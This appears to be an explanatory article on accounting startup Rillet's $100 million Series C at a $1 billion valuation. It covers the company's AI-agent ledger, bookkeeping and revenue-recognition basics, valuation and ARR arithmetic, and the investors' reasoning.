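# Rillet's $100 million funding round at a $1 billion valuation

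## What Rillet sells and what it announced

Rillet is a Spanish-American company that sells accounting software in which AI agents prepare many of the entries. In August 2026 it raised $100 million at a valuation of $1 billion. The investment firm ICONIQ, already a shareholder, led the round, a Series C (startups letter their main venture funding rounds in order). Lichtenberg (2026) broke the news in Fortune on August 18, in *Accounting AI startup Rillet reaches unicorn status with $1 billion valuation*. Rillet issued a press release on August 19, and Barchart's *Rillet Raises $100M Series C at $1B Valuation to Build Accounting Superintelligence* is a syndicated copy.

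### The bookkeeping behind the product

Businesses record their transactions by double entry. Each journal entry names at least two accounts, such as cash, rent or sales, and puts equal amounts on two sides, debit on the left and credit on the right. The words carry no sense of good or bad. A debit increases an asset or an expense. A credit increases a debt, the owners' stake or revenue, and each side reduces whatever the other increases. Suppose a software company pays $1,200 for a month of cloud hosting:

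| Account | Debit | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| Hosting expense | $1,200 | |
| Cash | | $1,200 |

The expense goes up and the cash goes down. Because the two sides must match, software can reject a half-finished entry, but an entry that balances can still be wrong. For example, the books would still balance if a clerk wrongly recorded the $1,200 as office rent. Choosing the right account, amount and month takes judgment, and Rillet proposes to share that work with AI.

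The general ledger is the master record of these entries, organized by account, and a company draws its financial statements from it. Most of the raw information starts in other systems, with customers' contracts in a sales database, card payments with a processor such as Stripe, and wages in a payroll system. Somebody has to turn all of it into debits and credits.

Timing complicates this, because cash often moves in a different month from the event behind it. If the hosting company bills for January on February 10, the January accounts will understate costs unless the accountant records the expense beforehand, in an entry called an accrual. On January 31 the accountant debits hosting expense for an estimated $1,200 and credits a liability account, which tracks money owed, for the same amount. Paying the bill clears the liability. If the bill is $1,260, the extra $60 is normally recorded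 in February. When customers pay in advance, the cash arrives before the company has earned it. If a client pays $12,000 on January 1 for a year's subscription, by the end of the month the company has earned $1,000 in revenue and still owes $11,000 worth of service.

At the end of each month, quarter or year, accountants complete and check the ledger, a process called the close. They compare the cash account with the bank's statement, record accruals, move the earned share of each subscription into revenue and look into balances that have jumped for no obvious reason. A group of companies also has to combine its subsidiaries' books, removing sales between them and translating currencies. Then the controller, the manager in charge of the accounts, reviews the result and locks the books for the period.

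The close is slow because invoices and statements arrive late and some steps can't start until others finish. Accountants can't combine the subsidiaries' results, for example, until each subsidiary has finished its own close. People also export figures from one system, rework them in a spreadsheet and type the result into another system, and a colleague then has to check it.

Sequoia Capital, which led Rillet's Series A in 2025, estimates in its post *Partnering with Rillet* that the manual work takes growing businesses on older systems 15 to 20 days a month, and says those systems need ten or more specialists to run. The post cites no survey and leaves unclear whether these are elapsed days or days of one person's labor. Spread over ten people, 15 to 20 days of labor would be about two days each, while the same number of elapsed days would fill most of the working month.

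Rillet's stated goal is a "zero-day close", with books so current that almost nothing is left to do at the end of the month. Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), another of the company's investors, explains in *Month-End Is Now Just Another Day* that staff still review and approve the work, but throughout the month instead of in a scramble at the end. According to a16z, the obstacle was technical, because human bookkeepers and traditional software were both better suited to working in batches, whereas an AI can do the job continuously. That is plausible for matching payments and sorting transactions into accounts, but continuous processing helps less with a bill that has not arrived. In the hosting example, a close on January 31 requires an estimate whatever software the company uses, and the accuracy of the January figures depends on that estimate.

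### ERP, recurring revenue and agents

A small business can keep its ledger in an accounting package such as Xero or Intuit's QuickBooks. Bigger ones buy enterprise resource planning (ERP) software, which runs a company's finances, and often its purchasing, stock or payroll, from one shared set of records. In *Backing Rillet*, an investment note from the venture firm Creandum, Specht (2024) estimated that roughly 200,000 American businesses outgrow their first package each year and described Oracle's NetSuite as the default choice for replacing it. Rillet first targeted the subscription businesses in this group and has since gone after larger companies.

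Customers use Rillet over the internet, with nothing to install. Rillet (2026) lists modules for the general ledger, customer invoices, supplier bills, bank reconciliation, the close, reporting and revenue recognition, which means applying the rules for when a sale counts as revenue. All of these are financial, and none are for running a factory or a warehouse, so "ERP" here means the accounting part of what the term often covers. The company says explicitly that its product replaces a customer's existing ERP rather than running alongside it.

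Rillet sells subscriptions, and investors judge subscription businesses by annual recurring revenue (ARR), the yearly value of the subscriptions in force on a given date. Fifty customers paying $2,000 a month make $1.2 million of ARR, even if the company has collected only one month's fees. New ARR is the amount added during a period, and it can change at a very different rate from total ARR. If a company starts with $10 million of ARR, then adds $1 million in one quarter and $2 million in the next, its new ARR doubles while its total ARR rises 18 percent, from $11 million to $13 million.

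An AI agent is software that uses an AI model, tools and data to carry out a task with several steps. Older accounting automation follows fixed rules, such as "post every payment to this supplier under hosting", and a chatbot only answers questions. An agent asked to prepare the January accruals might look up the past six hosting bills, find that January's is missing, estimate the amount, draft the entry with the old bills attached as evidence and send it to the controller. This flexibility is useful when a supplier changes its name or a bill doubles, which would break a fixed rule, but it also makes the agent's behavior harder to predict.

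### The founders and the launch

Nicolas Kopp and Stelios Modes founded Rillet in 2021, Kopp as chief executive and Modes as chief technology officer. Both had worked at N26, an app-based bank that began in Berlin in 2013, according to N26's *The first bank you'll love*. Sequoia Capital traces the idea for Rillet to the trouble the two had with conventional ledger software while N26 was growing.

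Kopp ran N26's American business, according to Specht and to Soni's Reuters report on Rillet's previous funding round. The Next Web's *Rillet raises $100mn at a $1bn valuation* attributes that role to Modes. This is probably a mistake, because Creandum vetted the founders before investing and its account matches the Reuters report.

Rillet launched publicly in mid-2024. The Next Web, relying on Tech Funding News, dates the launch to August. Tech.eu's *Rillet's AI-powered accounting platform attracts $13.5M investment* (2024) reported on July 29 that more than 70 customers were already using the software.

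These dates explain why the coverage disagrees about Rillet's age. Lichtenberg calls it a "two-year-old startup", which is correct counting from its launch. International Accounting Bulletin says it was "founded in 2024", while The Next Web uses both "two-year-old" and "founded in 2021" in the same article. The 2021 founding date is reliable because the company gives it and Creandum's *Automation-first accounting software* repeats it.

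Rillet reached a $1 billion valuation two years after its public launch and five years after its founding, so its growth looks faster when measured from the launch. The starting point also matters for The Next Web's report that Rillet ended its "first year" with 100 customers. That year cannot be 2021, because Rillet would then have had to lose customers to have about 70 in July 2024.

### Agents inside the ledger

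Kopp argued for Rillet's approach in the release, saying that access to a company's data is not enough for finance agents and that "they need to work inside the general ledger".

Rillet argues that older ERPs store finished transactions while accountants do the real work in spreadsheets and add-on tools. In its view, an AI product that sits on top of such a system repeats the pattern by taking data out, working on it elsewhere and sending a result back. The data may be stale by the time the agent finishes, and the record of who did what ends up in two places. An agent inside the ledger uses the same figures, accounting policies and approval rules as the staff, and its actions are recorded alongside theirs. The release, as carried by Barchart, still provides for human approval "where necessary".

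To tell the designs apart quickly, Rillet's *What is an AI-native ERP?* (2026) proposes asking whether a product is the accounting system or needs another one underneath it. The startup Truewind needs another system, since it tells customers to keep Sage or QuickBooks Online as their source of truth.

Specht also argued that AI needs clean records, and that years of tinkering by outside consultants have left most NetSuite customers with messy ones. This is a good argument for a fresh start, but it supports Rillet's particular design less, because a company can clean up its records while moving to any new ledger.

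There is also a reasonable case for using an outside agent. It can post entries through an older system's own interface, where that system allows it, so the customer doesn't have to replace the ledger. Sequoia Capital, though enthusiastic, calls that replacement a high-stakes proposition in a risk-averse field. A built-in design also ties the customer more closely to one supplier. A finance team that distrusts the AI can tighten the approval rules but, according to Rillet, cannot remove the AI without removing the system. CPA Trendlines' *Rillet’s Raise* (2026) treats the question as unsettled, with investors funding competing approaches: AI in the system of record, agents that work across the systems a company already has, or a new layer around the ERP.

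Rillet acknowledges in its explainer that many teams get real value from AI features added to an existing system, and that the built-in design matters most when the old accounting core is the bottleneck. It also says that "a small set of others" build their products the same way, and names Puzzle, which serves smaller businesses, as one with the same basic architecture. This is in tension with chief executive Kopp's claim to Lichtenberg that no other system on the market combines dependable ledger data with agents that can finish complex work from end to end.

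A direct test would run both designs on the same company's books and compare the hours and errors. Neither the release nor *Doubling Down on Rillet*, the announcement from lead investor ICONIQ, reports such a test. For now, the claim rests on an argument about the product's design and the fact that customers have bought it.

### "Accounting superintelligence"

Rillet promises "Accounting Superintelligence" in the release's headline. In AI research, superintelligence usually means a hypothetical system that far outperforms people at almost every intellectual task, but here the word is a slogan. The phrase doesn't appear again in the release, which gives no benchmark, error rate or threshold for judging whether Rillet has built such a thing. Pulse 2.0's *Rillet Raises $100 Million Series C At $1 Billion Valuation* attributes the term to the company and explains it as agents doing increasingly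 complex finance work in a live ledger, which just describes the product.

The release and ICONIQ put more emphasis on the word "harness", which engineers use for the software around an AI model that supplies its tools and data and limits what it may do. In accounting, this means that the ledger and its approval rules govern the agents, while accountants still make the judgment calls. That is a much smaller claim than superintelligence, and a customer can check it by looking at what the agents may post and who has to approve it.

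In July 2024 Tech.eu quoted Kopp as hoping to bring about, in "the next couple of years", accounting software that does all the work while a controller reviews the exceptions. In August 2026 he predicted that every company would run its finances with agents, in real time, within two to three years. The newer forecast is broader because it covers every company, but its time frame is no shorter.

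## The deal and the price

Rillet says it was not trying to raise money when it agreed to its Series C. Rohit Malhotra, who writes about startup funding in the newsletter Partner Growth, reports that the company went from a board meeting to a deal in 48 hours. Investors and founders usually settle the price and main terms in a short document called a term sheet, and lawyers then spend some weeks on the contracts. Because ten firms took part in this round, they probably agreed on the price within the 48 hours and signed the final contracts later, although Malhotra also uses the word "closed".

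ICONIQ could move this quickly because it had co-led Rillet's previous round a year earlier and had followed the company's results since. A new investor would have had to review the accounts and contracts and call customers before naming a price. According to Malhotra, ICONIQ's Seth Pierrepont felt that leading the new round was the obvious move after a year of watching Rillet win customers from established suppliers. Bek of Sequoia Capital called investing again an easy decision because Sequoia already had the context.

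An insider-led round is a mixed signal to outsiders. ICONIQ knew more about Rillet than an outsider would and chose to put in more money, which counts in the company's favor. But neither Malhotra nor the company mentions a competing bid, so it is hard to know what price competing bids would have produced. ICONIQ also had conflicting incentives, because a low price would get it more shares for its money, while a high one would let it raise the recorded value of the shares it already held. The firms that joined without an earlier stake provide a partial check on the price, though smaller participants normally accept what the lead investor has negotiated.

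### The investors and the board

Lichtenberg sorts the ten firms into the lead investor, three returning backers (Sequoia Capital, Andreessen Horowitz and Oak HC/FT) and six new ones (Bain Capital Ventures, Sequoia Global Equities, Battery Ventures, FirstMark, Scale Venture Partners and Creandum). The Next Web also lists Creandum as new.

Creandum was already an investor. It led Rillet's first announced funding in July 2024 with First Round Capital, Tech.eu reported, and Creandum gives 2024 as the year of its investment. *Rillet Secures $25 Million Series A* (2025), from Cooley, the law firm that advised Rillet on that round, also names Creandum as an existing investor, as does Rillet's Series A release (2025). The Series C release, in Barchart's copy, lists the participants without saying which are new, so someone may have misclassified Creandum when sorting them. Sequoia Global Equities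 at least shares a name with an existing shareholder. That leaves four clear newcomers, so Malhotra's description of the round as "insiders doubling down, not outsiders discovering" needs qualifying. First Round Capital and Susa Ventures, both early backers, are missing from the list. They may not have taken part, or may have invested too little to be mentioned.

It is unclear when Pierrepont joined the board. In its Series B release of August 2025, Rillet (2025) announced that Pierrepont and Alex Rampell of Andreessen Horowitz were joining, and Soni reported the same for Reuters. A year later, the Series C release calls Pierrepont a "new Rillet board member", and Lichtenberg also reports that Pierrepont is joining. Pierrepont may have spent the year as a non-voting observer, the 2025 appointment may never have taken effect, or the 2026 release may reuse old wording.

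This matters a little because the deal grew out of a board meeting. If Pierrepont was already a director, Pierrepont had a duty to all of Rillet's shareholders while also representing a buyer of its shares. Venture investors are often in this position, and a company can deal with it by having the other directors approve the price. The release doesn't describe how Rillet's board handled it.

### Four rounds, $208.5 million

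| Round | Announced | Amount | Led by | Reported valuation | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | July 29, 2024 | $13.5m | Creandum, First Round Capital | Not disclosed | $13.5m |
| Series A | May 28, 2025 | $25m | Sequoia Capital | Not disclosed | $38.5m |
| Series B | August 6, 2025 | $70m | Andreessen Horowitz, ICONIQ | About $500m | $108.5m |
| Series C | August 18, 2026 | $100m | ICONIQ | $1bn | $208.5m |

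Sacra, a firm that researches private companies, gives the same total in its profile *Rillet*. The total is also consistent with the $108.5 million that Rider reported for Crunchbase after the Series B, in *Fintech Startup Rillet Lands $70M Series B From a16z, Iconiq*. The release gives only "more than $200 million".

Rillet calls the Series C its third round "in the last year", but the three announcements span nearly 15 months, so The Next Web's "14 months" is closer. Even the Series B announcement came a year and twelve days before news of the Series C broke. Rillet also understated the time in 2025, when it said it had raised over $100 million "in under a year". The total passes $100 million only if it includes the seed round, which Rillet had announced a year and eight days earlier.

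The Series B valuation is less certain than the other figures in the table. Rillet did not disclose it, and the $500 million figure comes from an unnamed person close to the deal who spoke to Reuters. If it is about right, the headline valuation doubled in a year. If both valuations include the cash investors had just put in, the share price rose less. The shares that existed before the Series C would have been worth $900 million at the new price, up 80 percent from $500 million a year earlier. If the company issued shares to employees in between, the rise in the share price would be slightly smaller.

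Over the same year the number of customers roughly tripled, from "over 200" in the Series B release to "more than 600". The valuation per customer therefore fell by about a third, from about $2.5 million to about $1.7 million, even though ICONIQ says that Rillet has moved "decisively upmarket", toward bigger companies that ought to be worth more each. Malhotra nevertheless describes the rounds as a "valuation curve bending up fast". These numbers are rough, but with the customer counts as stated, the valuation per customer would have risen only if the Series B valuation had been below about $330 million.

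This is unsurprising, because investors in 2025 were paying mostly for future growth, and some of that growth has since happened. But it means the doubled valuation alone is poor evidence that investors have become more excited about Rillet.

### What $100 million buys

A valuation can describe a company before the new money arrives (pre-money) or after (post-money). If Rillet's $1 billion is post-money, the investors valued the existing business at $900 million and received 10 percent of the shares for their $100 million. If it is pre-money, the company was worth $1.1 billion with the cash included, and the investors received 9.1 percent. A founder who held 20 percent before the round would hold 18 percent after it in the post-money case and 18.2 percent in the pre-money case.

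The release doesn't specify whether the $1 billion valuation is pre-money or post-money. Sacra lists it as post-money, and so does HedgeCo.Net's *Rillet Raises a $100 Million Series C at a $1 Billion Mark* (2026), which also notes that Rillet did not disclose the stake it sold. Startups usually announce post-money figures, so 10 percent is the better guess for that stake.

The $1 billion valuation is also less reliable than it sounds, because a startup's shares don't all carry the same rights. Founders and employees generally hold common shares, or options to buy them, while venture investors almost always buy preferred shares, which carry extra rights. The most important is the liquidation preference, which lets preferred holders take back their original investment before common holders receive anything if someone buys the company. They can instead convert their shares into common ones and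 take their percentage of the sale price if that pays more.

In a simplified example, a company's only investor paid $100 million for 10 percent in preferred shares, and everyone else holds common. If the company sells for $2 billion, the investor converts to common and collects $200 million. If it sells for $500 million, 10 percent would be only $50 million, so the investor uses the preference and takes $100 million. The others share the remaining $400 million for their 90 percent, which is about $4.4 million per percentage point, compared with $10 million for the investor.

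Announced valuations multiply the price of the newest preferred share by the total number of shares, as if every share carried the same protection. Suppose the simplified company has an even chance of selling for $1 billion or $200 million. The investor gets $100 million back either way, so paying $100 million for the stake is reasonable, leaving aside interest and profit. The announced valuation will then be $1 billion, even though the company's expected sale price is $600 million. Real cases are less extreme, but they work the same way.

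The finance professors Will Gornall and Ilya Strebulaev estimated the size of the effect in *Squaring Venture Capital Valuations with Reality* (2020). They collected the share terms of 135 American unicorns (private companies with reported valuations above $1 billion) from legal filings and valued each class of share separately. On average, the reported valuation was 48 percent above their estimate of fair value, and 65 of the companies were worth less than $1 billion by that estimate. The gap was widest where recent investors had strong protections, such as the right to be repaid before all other shareholders.

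Dividing Rillet's $1 billion by 1.48 gives about $680 million. That estimate assumes Rillet's terms are like those of an average unicorn in Gornall and Strebulaev's sample. Rillet has not announced its terms, which could be more or less favorable to investors. American companies file these terms with the state in a certificate of incorporation, which is where Gornall and Strebulaev got theirs, so an outsider could look up Rillet's to make a better estimate.

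A headline valuation can also turn out to be wrong. In August 2026 the Italian company Bending Spoons bought Airtable, which makes software for building databases, at a $9 billion discount, according to a headline on Fortune's *Unicorns* page. In a sale like that, liquidation preferences can determine how much employees get.

### Which revenue doubled?

Sources differ on Rillet's most striking growth figure. The release says that the company "doubled new ARR in the last three months", while ICONIQ describes "ARR doubling in just the past quarter". The difference is large, because new ARR is only the recurring revenue added during a period, not the total.

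In an example with invented numbers, Rillet starts the quarter with ARR of $40 million, after adding $5 million the quarter before. If new ARR doubles, the company adds $10 million and finishes with $50 million. If total ARR doubles, it adds $40 million and finishes with $80 million. A $1 billion valuation would be 20 times ARR in the first case and 12.5 times in the second.

Lichtenberg uses the same wording as the release, as does *Announcing our investment in Rillet* (O'Driscoll, Ciplickas and Han, 2026), the post from Scale Venture Partners, one of the new investors. Malhotra agrees with ICONIQ and bases much of the newsletter's argument on annualized revenue having doubled "in a single quarter".

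Both claims could be true, but only if Rillet grew even faster than either one suggests. For ARR to double in a quarter, the company has to add as much as it had at the start. If that was also twice what it added in the previous quarter, then, ignoring cancellations, ARR must have doubled in that quarter too. For example, it might have gone from $20 million to $40 million and then to $80 million, with new ARR of $20 million followed by $40 million. A company whose ARR had quadrupled in six months would surely say so in its press release. Rillet made the weaker claim, and a new investor repeated it a day later, so it was very probably new ARR that doubled. Most likely, someone dropped the word "new" from ICONIQ's version.

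Rillet said in its 2025 Series B release that it had "doubled its ARR over the past 12 weeks", while Soni reported that ARR had doubled over 12 months. Doubling every 12 weeks, if sustained for a year, would multiply ARR about twenty-fold. Lichtenberg, drawing on an interview with chief executive Nicolas Kopp, wrote in 2026 that new ARR had doubled from one quarter to the next around the time of the Series B. If that is right, Rillet made the same mistake in its release as ICONIQ did.

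New ARR can double because one quarter was very good or because the previous one was poor, and a single large contract can change it a lot when the base is small. The release doesn't give either quarter's figure in dollars or specify whether Rillet subtracts cancellations. It also doesn't specify whether Rillet counts a subscription when the customer signs or starts using the ledger. Sacra puts a typical installation at four to six weeks, so if Rillet counts at signing, some of the new ARR from a busy quarter may come from customers who were still moving their books.

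### What the price implies about revenue

Investors often compare subscription companies by dividing valuation by annual recurring revenue (ARR). Rillet has not published its ARR, but dividing its $1 billion valuation by an assumed multiple gives the ARR that would justify the price.

| Multiple of ARR | ARR implied by $1bn | Average per customer, with 600 customers |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | $100m | $167,000 |
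| 20 | $50m | $83,000 |
| 50 | $20m | $33,000 |

Contract sizes would show which row is closest, but Sacra's profile doesn't give a typical one. Rillet sells through demonstrations and negotiated quotes. According to Sacra, the price depends on the features a customer uses and how complicated its business is, with no charge per user.

Malhotra reports that half of Rillet's customers came from Intuit, whose QuickBooks is a small-business package. If those 300 customers pay an average of $25,000 a year, they bring in $7.5 million in all. (This is a guess, and a company with several subsidiaries could pay far more.) The other 300 would then have to average about $308,000 for Rillet to reach $100 million of ARR, $142,000 to reach $50 million, or $42,000 to reach $20 million. Reaching $100 million would therefore require many large corporate contracts, which $20 million would not. Rillet has public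 companies among its customers, so $100 million isn't impossible, but a figure between $20 million and $50 million looks more likely.

For comparison, Ramp, which supplies corporate credit cards and finance software, was valued at $22.5 billion in September 2025 on annualized revenue of $1 billion, according to Fortune (2025). At the same multiple of 22.5 times revenue, Rillet would have an ARR of about $44 million, or $74,000 per customer. The comparison is imperfect because Ramp's valuation is almost a year older and Ramp was already a far bigger business. Ramp's core product is also a card, and income from card spending can fall as soon as customers spend less, whereas a subscription runs until its term ends. On the other hand, Ramp had shown that it could reach $1 billion of revenue, and investors usually pay a higher multiple for a small company only if they expect it to grow much faster.

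Comparing Rillet with listed software companies is harder still. HedgeCo.Net warns against treating the $1 billion like a stock-market valuation. Buyers and sellers of a listed share set a new price every trading day and can consult audited accounts. One lead investor set Rillet's price, for shares that probably carry a liquidation preference, and no one has to revise it until the next round or a sale. A multiple of 20 would therefore not mean quite the same thing for Rillet as for a listed rival growing at the same speed.

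A high multiple is easier to justify when revenue is growing fast. If Rillet had $50 million of ARR and doubled it within a year, the $1 billion valuation would be ten times the new ARR. If growth slowed to 30 percent, it would still be more than 15 times. Malhotra similarly writes that investors "are not paying for current revenue" but for "the slope".

### Why investors thought it was worth it

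In making the investors' case, O'Driscoll and colleagues write that Scale has backed companies in several areas of finance software, and that all the work those companies handle ends up in the general ledger. They call the ledger a finance chief's largest software expense and argue that whoever supplies it can also sell the tools around it. Their model is BILL, a payments company that Scale invested in in 2013, when it was just passing $10 million of annual recurring revenue, and that went public in 2019. According to Malhotra, Bek made the same bet on a larger scale, seeing bookkeeping as a way to win the rest of the finance department's work.

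The ledger is also hard to replace. O'Driscoll and colleagues say that companies switch only when they have outgrown what they have, not to try out a feature or save a little money. That makes customers valuable once Rillet has won them, but slow and expensive to win, which is a reason to raise a lot of money and to doubt that the latest growth rate will last.

Andreessen Horowitz's case rests more on the size of the market, which Amble, Andrusko and Rampell (2025) put at half a trillion dollars in *Investing in Rillet*. That is more than five times the $92.6 billion that The Next Web, citing Fortune Business Insights via Tech Funding News, gives for all ERP software in 2025. The larger figure includes the cost of the consultants who install and maintain these systems and the people who enter data and pull reports. Rillet can earn that money only if its software replaces their work and customers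 pay it a good part of what they save. The Series B release blurred the distinction between software and labor by calling accounting the biggest category in enterprise software, with a market of more than $500 billion, which implies that companies already spend that much on software.

The earliest thesis, which Specht wrote for Creandum in 2024, was more modest. Specht wanted Rillet to concentrate on medium-sized American businesses with recurring revenue, and thought this niche was big enough to support a $10 billion company. Large companies looked much less promising to Specht because they had spent years customizing their systems, a newcomer would struggle to match the range of features, and NetSuite probably still served businesses with more than $100 million of ARR well enough. Two years later, ICONIQ cites wins against Oracle Fusion and Workday in head-to-head evaluations as a reason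 for investing again. Either Rillet's product has improved enough to overcome Specht's objections, or the Series C investors are paying for a part of the market that is harder to win.

The investors also point to how much customers like the product. Sequoia Capital reported in 2025 that Rillet had a perfect rating on the review site G2 and a net promoter score above 70 (the percentage of customers who would warmly recommend it, minus the percentage who would not). ICONIQ says customers have grown more enthusiastic since. These are good signs, but both firms own shares in Rillet, and the 2025 scores date from when it had about a third as many customers.

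To triple the Series C investors' money, which is not an unusual target at this stage, Rillet would have to be worth $3 billion, assuming no further dilution. At ten times ARR, that takes $300 million of ARR, or about 3,600 customers paying $83,000 each. If later rounds dilute today's shareholders by a fifth, the company would have to be worth $3.75 billion and would need about 4,500 such customers, more than seven times what it has now. That is ambitious, but Specht estimates that 200,000 American businesses outgrow their first accounting package every year, so Rillet wouldn't lack potential customers.

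### What could make the price too high

Malhotra likes the deal but lists the doubts Rillet would have to resolve in a stock-market filing, including whether customers stay. Investors measure this with gross retention, the share of last year's ARR that remains after cancellations and downgrades, and net retention, which adds whatever the remaining customers have bought since. If customers paid $10 million last year, then cut $1 million through cancellations and downgrades and added $3 million in new purchases, gross retention is 90 percent and net retention is 120 percent.

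Rillet has published neither figure, and even a good one would not mean much yet. Customer numbers have tripled since August 2025, so about two-thirds of customers have used the product for less than a year. If most contracts run for a year or longer, most customers have never had to decide whether to renew. Most probably will, because replacing a ledger is difficult, though these newer customers were all willing to do it when they switched to Rillet.

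Another doubt concerns the cost of running the agents. Traditional software costs little to supply to one more user, but Rillet has to pay for the AI models its agents use, and Malhotra notes that this bill rises with usage. The Next Web, quoting Kopp, reports that agent activity is growing about 70 percent a month, which would be nearly fivefold growth in three months. Rillet's revenue does not automatically grow with usage because, according to Sacra, customers pay for features and complexity. A customer who runs its agents five times as often could cost Rillet much more while paying the same fee. Falling prices for AI models would help, as would using simpler models for simple jobs.

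Gross margin could make a large difference to how expensive the valuation is. If Rillet had $50 million of ARR and a gross margin of 80 percent, it would keep $40 million after the direct costs of providing its service, and the $1 billion valuation would be 25 times that amount. With a margin of 50 percent, it would keep $25 million, and the valuation would be 40 times that amount. Without knowing the margin, it's hard to say whether even a modest multiple of ARR would be cheap.

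Staff are another cost. Sacra reports that accountants and former auditors at Rillet move each customer's records to its system and stay until the first accounting close is complete. Sacra thinks this helps attract customers but limits growth, because Rillet can't hire these specialists as quickly as it can hire engineers. HedgeCo.Net asks whether $100 million is enough to displace suppliers like Oracle and SAP. Rillet has not said how much of its earlier funding is left or how quickly it is spending, but it wasn't looking for cash, so it presumably wasn't about to run out.

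The Information's *QuickBooks Challengers Are Fetching $1 Billion Valuations* links Rillet's rise to the rapid growth of AI startups such as Mercor and Replit, which need help with their books. Kopp told Lichtenberg that about 40 percent of customers are now outside tech and AI, which leaves about 60 percent in those sectors. Their share of revenue could be higher or lower. A slump in AI funding would hurt Rillet because some customers would shrink or close and new investors would probably pay less for any AI company.

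Six months before Rillet's round, the accounting-agent startup Basis raised $100 million at a $1.15 billion valuation, according to CPA Trendlines. Part of Rillet's valuation may therefore come from investors' general interest in AI accounting companies, which could fade even if Rillet performs well.

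## How the ledger turns business records into accounts

Rillet copies records from its customers' banks and from the systems they use for deals, payments, card spending and payroll, such as Salesforce, Stripe, Ramp and Rippling. It works out which contract and account each record belongs to and drafts the journal entries. Most of these steps follow fixed rules. Rillet uses AI models mainly to read documents, suggest matches for unusual bank transactions and estimate bills that have not arrived.

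### From a signed deal to a journal entry

Every 30 minutes, Rillet checks Salesforce for deals that salespeople have newly marked as won, according to Rillet's *Salesforce Integration*. It turns each one into a draft contract with the customer, products and prices filled in. The draft doesn't affect invoices or the ledger until someone reviews it. A company can also upload the signed contract as a file. Aura, Rillet's AI, fills in the dates, prices and billing schedule from the file for a user to confirm, according to Rillet's *Smart Contract Upload*.

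The software uses the confirmed contract to work out when to send invoices and how much revenue to record each month. Pascoe says in *AI With Controls* that Rillet uses conventional calculation tools for this arithmetic, never the language model. This should prevent arithmetic errors, though Aura might still misread a contract's end date.

Rillet can also import invoices, payments, refunds and credits directly from Stripe. Rillet's *Stripe Billing Integration Overview* says the software normally takes revenue dates from Stripe's billing period. This works as long as the customer gets the service during that period. If a company bills from April 1 but starts the service two weeks later, someone has to correct the dates.

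Payroll and card records mostly need sorting into the right accounts. If a company's payroll is $50,000, including $12,000 of tax withheld from employees, the entry debits wages for $50,000 and credits cash for $38,000 and a tax liability for $12,000. Bills that cover several months are harder. A $12,000 annual insurance premium should be recorded as an expense of $1,000 a month, and the software can only do that if it has the dates of coverage. For Ramp users, Aura finds these dates by reading the PDF of the bill, according to *September 2025 Product Update* (Pascoe, 2025).

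Rillet (2026) advertises more than 12,000 integrations. Most of these are probably banks and other financial institutions that it reaches through a service called Plaid, since Rillet gives the same number for those alone. Customers can also connect Rillet to more than 8,000 other apps through Zapier, an automation service, according to Business Wire's *Zapier and Rillet Partner on AI-Native Finance Stack*.

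Bank transactions are harder to identify, because a bank feed may show little more than a date, an amount and a cryptic description. Doades explains in *Your Cash Reconciliation Problem Isn't a Capacity Problem* that Rillet tries four methods in turn. If the payment came through a connected system such as Stripe, that system supplies the invoice details. Otherwise, a fixed algorithm looks for an open invoice or bill with a matching amount, a nearby date and a number that appears in the description. If that fails, Rillet applies rules the customer has written, such as one that books every payment to the landlord as rent. Similarity algorithms or Aura then suggest matches for the remaining transactions, based on how the company handled similar ones before.

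Rillet says it matches 95 percent of bank transactions automatically. Its overview attributes this to machine-learning models, but Doades says that for most customers, most of the volume is matched using data from connected systems. If so, AI does only a small part of the matching. Customers can let the software complete all high-confidence matches, only those their rules cover, or none.

| Step | Mostly fixed rules or AI? |
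|---|---|
| Importing deals, invoices and payments | Fixed rules |
| Reading an uploaded contract or bill | AI |
| Matching bank transactions | Fixed rules, then AI for the remainder |
| Calculating monthly revenue | Fixed rules |
| Estimating missing bills | AI |
| Translating currencies | Fixed rules |

Rillet gives inconsistent figures for the share of journal entries that are automatic across the whole ledger. *ASC 606 revenue recognition, native in the general ledger* (2026) puts it at 93 percent, while Rillet's overview, updated the same day, puts it at 99.7 percent. a16z found 99.86 percent among 56 Rillet customers, which it describes as early adopters and not a random sample. In a ledger with 10,000 entries a month, these rates would leave people to write 700, 30 or 14 entries, respectively. The figures may differ because the lowest is an average across companies, while the others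 pool all the entries and so are dominated by a few consumer businesses with huge numbers of small payments.

None of these percentages measures how much of the accounting work AI does. a16z counts every entry posted without a human keystroke, including imports and recurring entries that didn't involve an AI model. Counting entries also ignores difficulty, so a $20 card payment counts as much as an estimate of what a lawsuit will cost.

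### A $120,000 subscription

When a company records subscription revenue, the software can do calculations, but an accountant still has to make some decisions. The American revenue standard, ASC 606, has five steps. A company identifies the contract, identifies the separate things it has promised, works out the total price, divides that price among the promises, and records revenue as it fulfills each one.

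Suppose a software company sells a twelve-month subscription for $120,000 and bills the full amount on April 1. It makes one entry at billing and another at the end of each month:

| Date | Account | Debit | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 1 | Accounts receivable | $120,000 | |
| | Deferred revenue | | $120,000 |
| April 30, then monthly | Deferred revenue | $10,000 | |
| | Subscription revenue | | $10,000 |

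Accounts receivable is money that customers owe. When the customer pays, another entry moves the amount to cash. Deferred revenue is a liability because the company owes a year of service. By September 30, the company has recorded $60,000 of revenue, and $60,000 is still deferred.

Software can produce these entries from just the price, the dates and a method. Counting by days instead of months would change April's revenue slightly, to $9,863. Rillet's *Opening Balance Adjustments* lists this change of method as a common reason a new customer's balances don't match those in its old system.

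On October 1, the customer extends the subscription by six months, through the following September, for another $30,000. The accountant has to decide whether $30,000 is the standalone selling price, which is what the company would charge for those six months if it sold them separately. If it is, the extension counts as a separate contract, and the company continues to record $10,000 a month through March, then records $5,000 a month for the extension.

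If $30,000 is not the standalone price, the company treats the old contract as ended and a new one as begun. It adds the $30,000 to the $60,000 still deferred and spreads the $90,000 over the remaining twelve months, at $7,500 a month.

| Period | Monthly revenue if separate | Monthly revenue if combined |
|---|---|---|
| First April to September | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| October to March | $10,000 | $7,500 |
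| Second April to September | $5,000 | $7,500 |
| Total for 18 months | $150,000 | $150,000 |

The total is the same, but revenue from October to March is $60,000 in one case and $45,000 in the other. A startup about to raise money would probably prefer to report the $60,000.

The extension costs half as much per month as the original subscription. If the company still charges similar customers $10,000 a month, $5,000 doesn't look like a standalone price, and the combined treatment is probably right. ASC 606 allows some adjustment for circumstances, such as the selling costs saved by dealing with an existing customer, but those savings would rarely justify a 50 percent discount. If the company has halved its prices since April, the extension could well be a separate contract. If it negotiates every deal individually, there may be no obvious standalone price, and the accountant has to estimate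 one.

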